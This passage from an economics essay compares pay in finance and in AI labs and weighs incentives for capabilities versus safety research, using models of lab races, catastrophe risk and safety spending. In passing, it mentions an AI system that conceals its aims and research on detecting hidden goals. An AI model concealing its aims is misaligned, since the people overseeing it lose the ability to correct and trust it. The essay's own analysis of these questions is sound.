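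Acemoglu also admits that his theory is very hard to tell apart from Baumol's. Under both, societies that honour enterprise will have many entrepreneurs. The theories differ mainly on what a reform can achieve. If rewards simply direct talent, a modest change in the rules should produce a modest change in careers. In Acemoglu's model, a modest change may achieve almost nothing, because the existing mix of occupations keeps drawing newcomers into the same careers. But a shock big enough to push society past the tipping point could have effects that outlast it.

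### Pay and skill in American finance

Murphy and colleagues suspected that law and finance were taking talented Americans away from industry. Researchers have since often used finance to test the theory, because pay there rose much faster than elsewhere after 1980. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, compared finance with the rest of the nonfarm private sector from 1909 to 2006. Until 1933, finance workers earned over 50 percent more than others on average, and the share of them educated beyond high school was 17 percentage points higher. The education gap then narrowed, and by 1980 the pay gap had nearly disappeared. By 2000 both gaps had returned almost exactly to their 1930 levels.

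The timing matches the history of regulation in the United States, which restricted its banks heavily in the 1930s and lifted most of the restrictions in the 1980s and 1990s. Philippon and Reshef built an index from the rules on opening branches, on interest rates, and on combining ordinary banking with investment banking or insurance. They then tested whether a change in the index over five years predicted changes in relative education and pay over the next five. The index alone accounts for 40 percent of the variation in changes in relative education and 23 percent of that in relative pay. They argue that tight rules leave skilled people little room to be inventive.

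This is close to what Baumol would expect, since skilled people moved after the rules changed. Philippon and Reshef also answer the objection that financial crises drove both regulation and pay. Congress tightened the rules after the crisis of 1929 to 1933, and pay fell. It loosened them after the crises of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and pay rose. Still, the evidence covers only a few big rule changes in one country over one century, and much else changed in the same years.

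Skill explains only part of the pay in finance. Allowing for education, finance workers earned 3 percent less than expected in 1980 and 51 percent more in 2005. Some of that premium compensates for incomes that had become less certain and came later in a career. After adjusting for this, Philippon and Reshef estimate an advantage of 20 to 30 percent for a moderately cautious worker. In an earlier version, *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Financial Industry* (2009), they estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the whole pay gap in recent years was rents, meaning pay above what the workers could have earned elsewhere. They do not claim to know whether finance jobs are worth less to society than the jobs these people would otherwise have had, and nobody can say whether the move into finance did harm without knowing that.

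### Did higher pay bring in abler people?

Education is a rough measure of ability, and Swedish records offer a better one. Almost every Swedish man used to take military aptitude tests at 18 or 19, before choosing a career. Each man received a score from 1 to 9 for reasoning and another, from a psychologist, for traits such as persistence and emotional stability. *Since You're So Rich, You Must Be Really Smart* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2022) matches these scores to the earnings and employers of the whole Swedish workforce from 1990 to 2017. It estimates women's ability from their school grades.

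Finance workers in Sweden earned about 10 percent more than other private-sector workers in the mid-1980s and about 70 percent more in 2014, a rise similar to that in the United States. They also scored 0.85 points above average on the reasoning scale, somewhat more than a third of a standard deviation. But their lead in ability stayed flat or shrank as the pay gap widened. Men with the top reasoning score were about 1.2 times as common in finance as elsewhere, and that ratio hardly changed until it rose slightly after 2014. For men with the top personality score, the ratio fell from 2.5 to about 2.

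Average ability in a growing sector can fall even as the sector attracts more able people, because it also has to hire less able ones. In the worked example, if the second sector raises its pay by 20 percent, to 72A², the dividing line drops from 1.67 to 1.39, and all the newcomers are less able than the people already there. But finance's share of Swedish employment stayed roughly constant, so growth can't have hidden an improvement. Emigration to London or New York can't have hidden one either, because the result barely changed when Böhm and colleagues added the emigrants back into the figures.

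Böhm and colleagues attribute less than a fifth of the rise in finance's relative pay to changes in talent and education together. They attribute up to half to rent-sharing, in which a firm passes on part of its unusually high profits to its staff. The pay of unspecialized workers supports this explanation. In 1990, a doorkeeper at a Swedish financial firm earned 7 percent more than a doorkeeper elsewhere, and by 2010 the difference was 43 percent, although the job at a financial firm probably hadn't come to require so much more talent.

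More talented outsiders may not have competed for these well-paid jobs because most people in finance had entered by the age of 30, which makes it difficult for someone established elsewhere to switch. Böhm and colleagues also find what they call suggestive evidence that family ties and local connections help people get in. A sector can therefore pay very well for a long time without attracting more of the most talented people, if getting in requires an early start or connections.

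Shu's *Are the "best and brightest" going into finance?* covers a narrower group, graduates of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1994 to 2012. Among those who studied science and engineering, higher grades strongly predicted more patents later. Higher grades also predicted a lower chance of taking a first job in finance. Only 6.5 percent of the top quarter of students went into finance, according to Mic's *Are You a Social Creature With a Meh GPA?*, a news summary of the study. On this evidence, finance was not mainly taking the people best prepared to invent things.

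Grades may partly reflect career plans, since a student who already intends to become a banker has less reason to excel in physics. The differences in grades began in the first year, which could mean that the two groups differed in ability from the start, or that many students had already chosen a career. Even a middling MIT engineer who goes into finance might otherwise have invented something, and Shu's comparison of who left for finance can't show how many inventions were lost as a result.

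Shu's 2014 version of the study examined the sudden loss of finance jobs after the 2008 crisis. Most of the lost openings were in less mathematical areas, such as investment banking, and the loss mainly affected management and economics students without a second major in science or engineering. A smaller financial industry therefore doesn't automatically move many more people into scientific research, because some of the students who miss out on finance jobs were never likely to become researchers.

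### Where the finance studies disagree

The American and Swedish studies disagree on whether finance workers became more skilled as their pay rose. Much of the disagreement comes from using education to measure skill. In Sweden, too, finance gained graduates faster than other sectors. Among men, the gap between finance and other sectors in the share with a university degree grew from 10 to 24 percentage points. But over the same period, the share of all Swedish men in the data who had a degree doubled, and the average ability of graduates fell by about a third of a standard deviation. Finance seems to have hired people with more education than before but similar ability.

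Böhm and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened in the United States. Among American men born between 1950 and 1969, a group whose overall education levels were not rising, finance gained no educational lead even though its relative pay rose strongly. This is a good reason to doubt that American finance workers became much more able after 1980, but it doesn't apply to the earlier period, when skilled workers left finance under the regulations of the 1930s. Sweden began deregulating in 1983, but the Swedish ability records start in 1990, so the study would miss any talented people who entered finance in between. By 1990, finance workers already earned about 20 percent more than others, though most of the pay rise came later.

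The studies also disagree about the most talented people. Böhm and colleagues cite Goldin and Katz, who found that a growing share of Harvard graduates went into finance, and Célérier and Vallée, who studied French engineers. In France, the pay advantage of finance grew most for graduates of the best engineering schools, so pay came to rise more steeply with ability, as the theory of Murphy and colleagues requires. In Sweden, the pay advantage grew at every level of ability, with no lasting extra gain at the top. Differences in how ability was measured may explain some of this. The top Swedish score covers the best 4 percent of men, so a shift among the best one in a thousand would hardly show.

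Böhm and colleagues do find a small movement of this kind. Among Swedish engineering graduates with the top reasoning score, the share entering finance rose from about 1 percent in 1990 to 3 percent in 2014. How much this shift matters depends on whether progress relies on a handful of exceptional people, as in Murphy and colleagues' model, or on many more very good ones. None of these studies shows which is true.

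### Taxes and the choice of profession

In the worked example, an income tax wouldn't change who goes where. A 40 percent tax turns 100A into 60A and 60A² into 36A², which are still equal at A = 1.67. Taxes can affect the choice only if people also want something from their work that the government doesn't tax. Suppose a woman could earn $200,000 as a banker or $100,000 as a teacher, and would give up as much as $70,000 a year in take-home pay to teach. Without a tax, teaching would cost her $100,000 a year, so she goes into banking. With a 40 percent tax, it would cost her $60,000, so she teaches.

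In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) model how income should be taxed when taxes influence which professions talented people choose. They use earlier estimates suggesting that the best-paid professions tend to impose costs on others, while many lower-paid ones benefit others. In their model, the best income tax would take more from the rich and subsidize additional earnings for people with middle incomes.

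The gains from such a tax are small, and much smaller than those from taxing or subsidizing particular professions, because an income tax treats a surgeon and a speculator with the same income alike. Lockwood and his co-authors also stress that their results depend on the size of the externalities and on which professions people regard as substitutes, and economists know little about either. Society may gain a good deal if a tax persuades bankers to become teachers, but almost nothing if they become corporate lawyers instead.

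## Is capabilities research like rent-seeking?

Capabilities research isn't rent-seeking in the ordinary sense. A researcher who finds a better way to train a model gives her lab a product that people choose to buy, and adds to what other researchers know. But rent-seeking is harmful because it pays the person doing it more than it is worth to society, and productive work can do that too. Whether capabilities research does depends on how its private return compares with its social return.

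### What a race pays for

Suppose one lab will release a new model in March, a rival will release an equally good one in June, and whichever lab is first will win contracts worth $3 billion. A researcher at the slower lab finds a method that saves four months, so her lab releases its model in February instead. It gains the $3 billion, but nearly all of that comes from the rival. Customers get such a model only one month earlier, which is worth perhaps $200 million to them. The research has real value, but most of the reward is for getting ahead, and that part closely resembles a rent.

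A race also affects how much danger a lab will accept. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the stakes of all three. If a lab takes a month longer, the danger falls because safety research has more time to catch up, but the lab's profits are postponed, at a cost of 0.25 percent a month. A lab that counted the benefit to all three would wait whenever a month's delay cut the total hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added together) by more than 0.25 percentage points. But two thirds of the benefit goes to its rivals, so a lab that counts only its own share waits only if the cut exceeds 0.75 points. In Gan's scenario, a month's delay at racing speed would cut the hazard by 8.3 points, so the labs should slow down even for selfish reasons. Gan attributes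 their failure to do so to the contest for the prize.

In Gan's model, racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common limit on research, chosen for their joint benefit, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent. The difference in risk comes from the contest between the labs and from each lab ignoring the harm to the others. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90 percent of the difference. Removing it second eliminates less, and the average for the two orders is 65 percent. That average falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

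These figures show how a prize could produce a dangerous race, but they aren't evidence that it has. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also sets the strength of the contest at whatever level makes the labs put half their compute into capabilities, so the contest accounts for whatever the other motives don't explain. Lab leaders who thought the danger was small would race too. But the model understates the problem in one respect, because it counts only what the labs stand to lose and leaves out the harm to everyone else.

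### What a lab can't charge for

The private return to capabilities research can also be lower than the social return. Someone who would pay $200 a month for a model but gets it for $20 gains the other $180, and competition between labs pushes prices down further. A biologist who uses the model to find a drug target pays only for the subscription and gives the lab no share of the drug. Other labs learn from published papers, from former employees and from studying the product. For these reasons, economists usually expect companies to do too little research. Gan's model leaves out the benefits to customers.

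Whether these benefits outweigh the harms depends mostly on how capabilities research changes the risk of catastrophe. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values avoiding one death at about $10 million, a standard figure in American safety policy. At that rate, an advance that raised everyone's risk of dying by a hundredth of a percentage point would cost each American $1,000, or some $340 billion nationally. Few single advances can give users benefits worth that much more than they pay. But if advances leave the risk unchanged or lower it, labs may well be doing too little capabilities research.

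Jones thinks the labs' actions "clearly" have huge externalities and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. This is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how large the externalities are, or even whether they are positive or negative overall.

### Who pays for safety?

Safety research is largely a public good, which benefits people whether or not they paid for it, so companies generally underfund it. But they pay for some of it because customers dislike models that insult them or give bad advice.

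*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety this motive produces. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When a chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency, not the provider, loses reputation or pays the fine. Both can prevent accidents by collecting data for safety training. The provider first decides how much to collect, then bargains with each agency separately over the fee for using the model. Next, each agency decides how much data of its own to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

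An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the agency's own data, n is the provider's, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. b is how much accidents cost, and β is how quickly extra data reduces them. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own records. Tsoy solves the model backwards from the last step. Each agency has a target level of safety and collects only the data it still needs after using the provider's.

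A hypothetical case shows why the provider may do too little. Forty agencies each want the protection that 50 of their own examples would give. Each example costs 1 to collect, whoever collects it, and ρ is one half, so 100 examples from the provider replace 10 of each agency's own. Through bargaining, the provider gets half of what it saves the agencies.

| | Provider collects nothing | Provider's own choice | Cheapest for everyone together |
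|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's examples | 0 | 100 | 400 |
| Each agency's own examples | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Protection reached | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total cost | 2,000 | 1,700 | 1,600 |

With 400 examples, the provider would save the agencies 800, receive 400 in fees and spend all 400 on the data. With 100 examples, it receives 200, spends 100 and keeps 100. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for the larger collection, but each bargains alone. In this case the shortfall wastes money without making the chatbots less safe, because the agencies fill the gap. A shortfall can also reduce safety if the best plan is for the provider to go beyond the level the agencies aim for.

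Competition leads each agency to spend more on safety than would maximize the agencies' joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from the others. The same wish to take business from rivals speeds up Gan's labs.

Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If a regulator shifts part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, investment stays the same and the provider charges higher fees. Additional liability raises investment if training can prevent most accidents. A subsidy to the provider could make up for what the agencies fail to pay.

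Tsoy leaves catastrophic risk out of the model, and the results don't extend to it easily. The agencies buy safety because they pay for their own accidents, but no company could pay for a catastrophe. The agencies would buy a lot of protection against bad legal advice and very little against an AI system that conceals its aims. So commercial demand is a better reason to expect reliable products than to expect enough of the safety research that people at METR care about most.

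### When safety work serves the lab

Safety research can also bring a lab private gains that do nothing for the public. A lab may fund it mainly to look responsible to customers, recruits and officials, or to support the claim that a careful company ought to reach powerful AI first. It may also press for safety rules that it already meets and that smaller rivals can't afford. In Tsoy's model, a very strict standard can drive a provider out of the market, and its competitors might welcome that. Lobbying for such a standard to exclude rivals would be rent-seeking in the ordinary sense, so the term fits some work done in the name of safety better than it fits pretraining research.

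Safety research can be useful even when a lab funds it for selfish reasons. A method for detecting hidden goals in a model works equally well if the lab paid for it to impress a regulator. But a lab with that motive may favor problems that embarrass it now, such as rude answers, over subtle flaws in future systems that may never embarrass it. Outsiders can check whether a lab publishes findings that reflect badly on its own models, and whether the rules it supports would place any burden on it.

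The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk, but each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Even if every lab had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the modeled chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Critics could see the accord as an attempt to look careful without giving up much. It is equally consistent with companies wanting more safety but fearing they would lose the race if they slowed down alone.

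### How much safety should a society want?

Growth economists have asked how much safety work would be best for society. Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016) models researchers as looking for ideas that either raise consumption or save lives. As people get richer, they value additional purchases less and additional years of life more. If this happens fast enough, the best policy keeps moving researchers into life-saving work, even though consumption then grows more slowly than it could. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this shift a "pivot to safety".

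The pivot depends on γ, which economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. Most estimates from financial markets and from how people choose their working hours put γ above 1, which favours the pivot.

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a draft of a 2020 working paper, applies the idea to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The yearly risk is proportional to C^ε/H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total output of safety goods, such as pollution controls or laboratory protection. The exponents determine what growth does to the world:

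- If ε is smaller than β, growth in both sectors makes the world safer, and a fixed share of people working on safety is enough.
- If ε is somewhat larger than β, a fixed share leads to disaster. With γ above 1, the best policy moves almost everyone into safety in the long run, and the yearly risk rises for a time and then falls.
- If ε is much larger than β, safety can't keep up and a catastrophe eventually happens whatever people do.

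Aschenbrenner thinks the middle case is most likely, because risk seems to have grown over the past century even as people spent more to reduce it. But the evidence is limited, and he considers the hopeless case "surprisingly possible".

In this model, the best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is βδv/(1 − εδv), where δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a life, measured in years of consumption. Aschenbrenner's illustration uses a β of 0.3, an ε of 0.4, a risk of 0.1 percent a year, a year of life worth four years' consumption, and a discount rate of 2 percent a year. Ignoring growth, v is then about 190, and roughly 6 percent of workers should be in safety. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the share rises to nearly half.

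Aschenbrenner chose some of the other numbers so that about 95 percent of today's workers would be in the consumption sector, so the 6 percent is not an independent finding. The simulation also moves workers into safety before it moves scientists, and it keeps nearly all scientists on consumption today. That order makes sense if safety is mostly a matter of applying known safeguards, but AI developers lack some of the basic knowledge. In Gan's model of safety compute, by contrast, starting early is better because early knowledge protects everything that follows.

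### From shares of workers to shares of GDP

Jones returned to the subject in 2025 and estimated how much to spend on reducing AI's existential risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it cannot be removed, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the rest. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, optimal spending in Jones's model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large, and rises to 29.5 percent if one future generation counts as well. Over ten million runs with varied assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but it is zero in a third of the runs.

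The baseline figure doesn't follow from Jones's assumptions. With GDP at $85,000 a person, spending 15.8 percent of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version appears to measure the value of life in single years of income but spending in ten-year blocks, which makes safety look about ten times as valuable as it should. With consistent units, the first dollar spent would buy about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best baseline policy would be to spend nothing. There is still a case for spending if it reduces risk considerably more effectively than Jones assumes, if the risk is several times higher, or if later generations count.

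Jones also offers a rougher calculation, in which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. The result is 1.8 percent of GDP, or about 0.2 percent with the same correction, which would still be about $50 billion a year in the United States. If a technical safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including compute, the 600 to 1,200 now working worldwide cost about $1 billion a year. Jones's two calculations differ so much because they rest on different assumptions about what the first few billion dollars would achieve, and neither assumption comes from data on AI safety research.

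Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". They find that a planner who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 1 percent would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. This assumes the spending removes the danger completely, so the figure is the most the planner would give up for perfect safety. How much to spend on safety researchers depends on how much they can lower the risk.

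### The case for going faster

Some people think faster capabilities research makes the world safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which shares its title with Aschenbrenner's earlier draft, gives the most careful version of the argument. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe a year. A society that takes 20 years to move beyond it runs a total risk of about 2 percent, and one that takes ten years runs about 1 percent. If later technology is safer, speed shortens the dangerous period. If technology never becomes safe enough, a catastrophe eventually happens regardless of speed.

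Faster growth also makes people rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In an illustration with γ at 1.5 and a risk of 0.1 percent a year today, the yearly risk rises for a few more decades and then falls, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The effect is small, but it contradicts the common intuition that slower growth is safer.

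The newsletter Faster, please! applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to the danger. It also argues that rich, technologically advanced countries have more ways to deal with problems as they appear.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result, however, applies to a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technologies together. In one of their examples, protection improves at a fixed pace while risky technology speeds up, and the chance of survival falls to zero. Moving a researcher from safety to capabilities is much closer to that example, so their argument for more research of every kind doesn't support taking people away from safety.

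Their conclusion also weakens if the danger comes from developing a new technology rather than living with it. If each new system carries a fixed risk when someone first builds it, building the same systems sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping before the most dangerous ones would lower it. The fall in risk also depends on a planner who tightens safety policy as society gets richer, and competing labs may not do that. The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high", though a rate could still be too high.

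Gan reaches the opposite recommendation largely because of a different assumption about how safety improves. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up with time, and each extra month cuts the remaining danger by about 8 percent. If time brought no such knowledge, delay would only prolong exposure to systems already in use. In the ten-step argument, by contrast, the safety steps speed up along with everything else. Real safety research probably has some of both features, since researchers need advanced models to study and time to study them.

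### Facts and values

Much of this disagreement is about facts. People differ on how likely a catastrophe is, how much a safety researcher lowers that risk, and whether safety depends more on time or on better models to study. They also differ on how much users gain from AI beyond what they pay. Evidence could in principle settle all of these questions, although evidence about the likelihood of a catastrophe might come too late to help prevent one.

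Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Someone who is ill may reasonably accept more risk for an earlier cure than someone who thinks mainly of people not yet born. Even if transformative AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, Growiec and Prettner's planner would develop it only if the one-off chance of extinction were below 0.28 percent. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones found in a 2024 paper that explosive growth is worth an existential risk only if γ is close to 1 or AI greatly lengthens lives. Whether AI can lengthen lives is a factual question, but people with different values could disagree about how many extra years would justify a given chance of extinction. The choice of γ depends on both facts and values, since economists can measure how people trade money against risk in their own lives, but nobody has to accept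 those measurements as the right guide to risking everyone's lives.

Factual disputes usually matter more than disputes about how much weight to give future people. Among people who care mainly about those now alive, someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should value a given proportional reduction a hundred times as highly as someone who puts it at 0.1 percent. Counting one future generation only triples the value in Jones's model. But for people who give full weight to everyone who might ever live, even a very small added risk can outweigh any present benefit of faster research.

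## How strongly does pay draw researchers to capabilities?

A researcher at a frontier lab can earn several times what a safety nonprofit, a government institute or a university would pay her. Most of the difference comes from shares, which only companies can give. But the labs also employ safety researchers and seem to pay them much like their other researchers, so pay differs more between employers than between capabilities and safety work.

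### What each employer pays

American employers have to state the salary when they apply for a foreign recruit's visa. OpenAI's applications list base salaries of $245,000 to $685,000 for AI researchers and $165,000 to $290,000 for salespeople, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. These figures leave out bonuses and shares, and the shares are usually worth more than the salary. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Google's average when it went public was about a sixth of that, after adjusting for inflation.

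British subsidiaries have to publish accounts that cover both salaries and share awards. OpenAI's London company had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £87.3 million on wages and £168 million on share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). The average package more than doubled in a year, and AI researchers received the highest pay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. The office also employs sales and government-affairs staff, so a typical researcher may well earn more than the average. Anthropic's British staff cost much less in the accounts described in City AM's *Anthropic*, but those accounts are older.

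| Employer | What the figure covers | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, AI researchers, late 2025 | Base salary | $245,000 to $685,000 |
| OpenAI, all staff, 2025 | Share awards | $1.5 million on average |
| OpenAI's British company, 2024 | Salary and shares | £1.1 million on average |
| OpenAI's British company, 2025 | All staff costs | £2.3 million on average |
| Anthropic's British company, accounts filed in 2025 | All staff costs | Almost £560,000 on average |
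| Britain's AI Security Institute, 2025 advertisements | Salary | £65,000 to £145,000 |

The top salary at the AI Security Institute is about a sixteenth of the average package at OpenAI's office in the same city. The comparison leaves out the institute's civil service pension, but that wouldn't close the gap. METR, which competes with the labs for staff, has advertised research salaries well above $200,000. These overlap with OpenAI's base salaries, but METR can't match the shares OpenAI gives its staff. Universities pay the least. An American postdoctoral researcher commonly earns $60,000 to $80,000, though some machine learning posts pay more.

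The largest figures come from Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026. The offer price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion in equity (Compton, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, 2026), an average of about $44 million each. At least 400 early hires held $100 million or more (Fore, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, 2026). If those 400 averaged $250 million, the other 4,900 would average $27 million.

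This wealth built up as the share price rose, so it is a poor guide to what Anthropic offers a recruit today. Investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. Shares worth $2 million then would be worth about $16 million at the IPO price, before allowing for the new shares Anthropic has issued since. For a $2 million grant made now to grow as much, the company's value would have to reach $12 trillion. Past fortunes may still attract recruits who expect similar luck, but our doctoral student's offer is closer to OpenAI's yearly averages than to $44 million.

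### Safety and capabilities staff at the same lab

No lab publishes pay by team, so there is only indirect evidence on whether safety staff earn as much as their colleagues. In a podcast interview in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company assigns each recruit to a level and doesn't negotiate over it. That makes it hard to pay the alignment team less than the pretraining team, unless managers put alignment researchers on lower levels. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who oversees its work on severe risks, at $555,000 plus equity. That salary is towards the top of the range for AI researchers in OpenAI's visa applications, as one would expect for a senior manager.

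For most researchers, safety and capabilities jobs at the same lab probably pay about the same. Pay may be less equal at the very top. The biggest packages of 2025 went to people known for building models, and a lab that fears losing its best pretraining researcher to a rival has more reason to give a special bonus to her than to an evaluator whom no rival is trying to hire.

If so, the student has no strong financial reason to choose the pretraining team over the alignment team, but a very strong one to choose either over METR, the AI Security Institute or the university. An evaluator at METR who wants more money can likewise move to a lab and keep doing safety research, so pay draws safety researchers into the labs more than it draws them out of safety.

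Lab pay still draws people into capabilities research, because that is where most of the vacancies are. Suppose a lab has 20 openings for capabilities researchers and one for a safety researcher, all at the same salary. If high pay attracts 21 people who would otherwise have stayed in universities, 20 of them end up in capabilities, even if half of them would have preferred safety. Management sets that ratio when it decides how many people each team may hire. Raising or lowering everyone's pay would change how many people the lab attracts and how good they are, but not how it divides them between capabilities and safety.

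A move from a nonprofit to a lab can also change the safety work itself, even though the number of safety researchers stays the same. The researcher gets more compute but has less freedom to publish, and now owns shares whose value depends on the lab's success.

### The bidding of 2025

Meta set off the most extreme competition for researchers in the summer of 2025, while trying to catch up with the leading labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers and executives at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. Meta hired more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. In August, OpenAI gave some of its researchers and engineers a one-time bonus.

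The parties dispute many of the sums. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was misrepresenting the offers, that only a few senior people could get anything on that scale, and that the money was not a simple signing bonus. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received $100 million for signing. Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts, since Altman could make Meta look desperate and Meta didn't want every recruit to expect $100 million.

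Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly turned down a package from Meta that could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years. Meta called that description of the offer inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta a few months later, so his initial refusal is weak evidence of what he would have turned down permanently.

Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to a conversation, and that Anthropic would not depart from its pay levels to match individual offers. He attributed the refusals to belief in the company's mission. That may be true of many of them, but he is their employer, and money could also explain some refusals. An employee who held $20 million in Anthropic shares in September 2025 would have had about $160 million at the IPO price, again before allowing for new shares. An employee who left for Meta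 would have forfeited any unvested shares. Someone who expected even half of that rise could refuse a very large offer for purely selfish reasons.

Most of this bidding moved people from one company's capabilities research to another's, which doesn't directly change the split between capabilities and safety. It probably matters more because it raised pay for other researchers. Rivals had to spend more to keep their staff, and the average package at OpenAI's London office doubled in the same year, though its rising share price would have increased the cost of share awards anyway. The bidding also fits the theory of Murphy and colleagues that the ablest people go where rewards rise most steeply with ability. A nonprofit can perhaps compete for a good engineer by adding $100,000 to her salary, but not for someone with an offer of $300 million over four years. That offer is worth $75 million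 a year, enough to fund 75 safety researchers at $1 million each, including compute, the figure used earlier to estimate the cost of the whole field.

### How shares hold people in place

Companies usually hand over a grant of shares gradually, often over four years, in a process called vesting. An employee who leaves early loses any unvested shares. Suppose a researcher joins a lab with a grant of $2 million, a quarter of which vests each year, and the share price then triples. If she leaves after two years, she gives up shares that were worth $1 million when she joined and are now worth $3 million. Her financial incentive to stay is therefore strongest when the company is doing best. Labs can also make further grants before the first has fully vested, so she may always have unvested shares to lose.

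Until recently, even vested shares were hard to cash in, because the labs were private and staff could sell only when their company arranged a tender offer. In a tender offer, investors buy shares from employees at a set price. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), but an employee who wanted to sell everything might have to wait years for enough tender offers.

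The stock market listings of 2026 are changing this. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, and OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June, but Altman said in September that concerns about AI safety would keep it from going public in 2026. Ingham notes that critics suspect the company's finances contributed to the delay.

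Employees may not be able to sell all their shares as soon as their company is listed. A lock-up is a period after an IPO when existing shareholders can't sell, so that a flood of sales doesn't depress the price. Before its listing, Anthropic considered letting some holders sell in the IPO itself while imposing longer lock-ups than usual on later sales, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the offering, out of 980 million. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $2 billion, less than 1 percent of what the staff reportedly held, and some of the sellers may not have been staff. An unusual rule also lets employees cash in part of their holdings immediately, according to the German newspaper MOZ's *Anthropic-Börsengang* (2026).

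As these restrictions end, pay should matter somewhat less. A researcher with $20 million can draw 2 percent of it a year, or $400,000, and barely reduce the capital. The difference between a lab's salary and METR's would no longer affect how she lives. Economists call the pay someone gives up for a job she prefers a compensating differential, and rich people can afford a large one. On the day trading began, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility of mass departures. After two weeks of trading, it is far too early to tell whether they will happen.

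Even a large exodus wouldn't necessarily help safety research. Some people would go to nonprofits or start new ones, and some would retire. Others would use the money to found companies that do capabilities research, as former employees of the big labs have often done. The alignment team would lose people too, and because it is much smaller than the pretraining team, losing a few of its most experienced members could hurt it more. Everyone who joined recently would still have a financial reason to stay, because their shares wouldn't have vested.

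### Donations from lab staff

Lab shares may also pay for safety research elsewhere. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. That came to about $21 billion in February 2026, when Forbes estimated that each had more than $3.7 billion, and Anthropic's value has risen much further since. For most of the company's history, new employees could also pledge up to half of their equity to nonprofits, and Anthropic would add three times as much. Anthropic no longer offers those terms, but they were open to early employees, who hold the most valuable shares.

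Even a fairly small share of this money would be large for safety research. Anthropic's staff reportedly hold $232 billion. One percent of that is $2.3 billion, more than twice the roughly $1 billion a year that now goes to all technical safety research.

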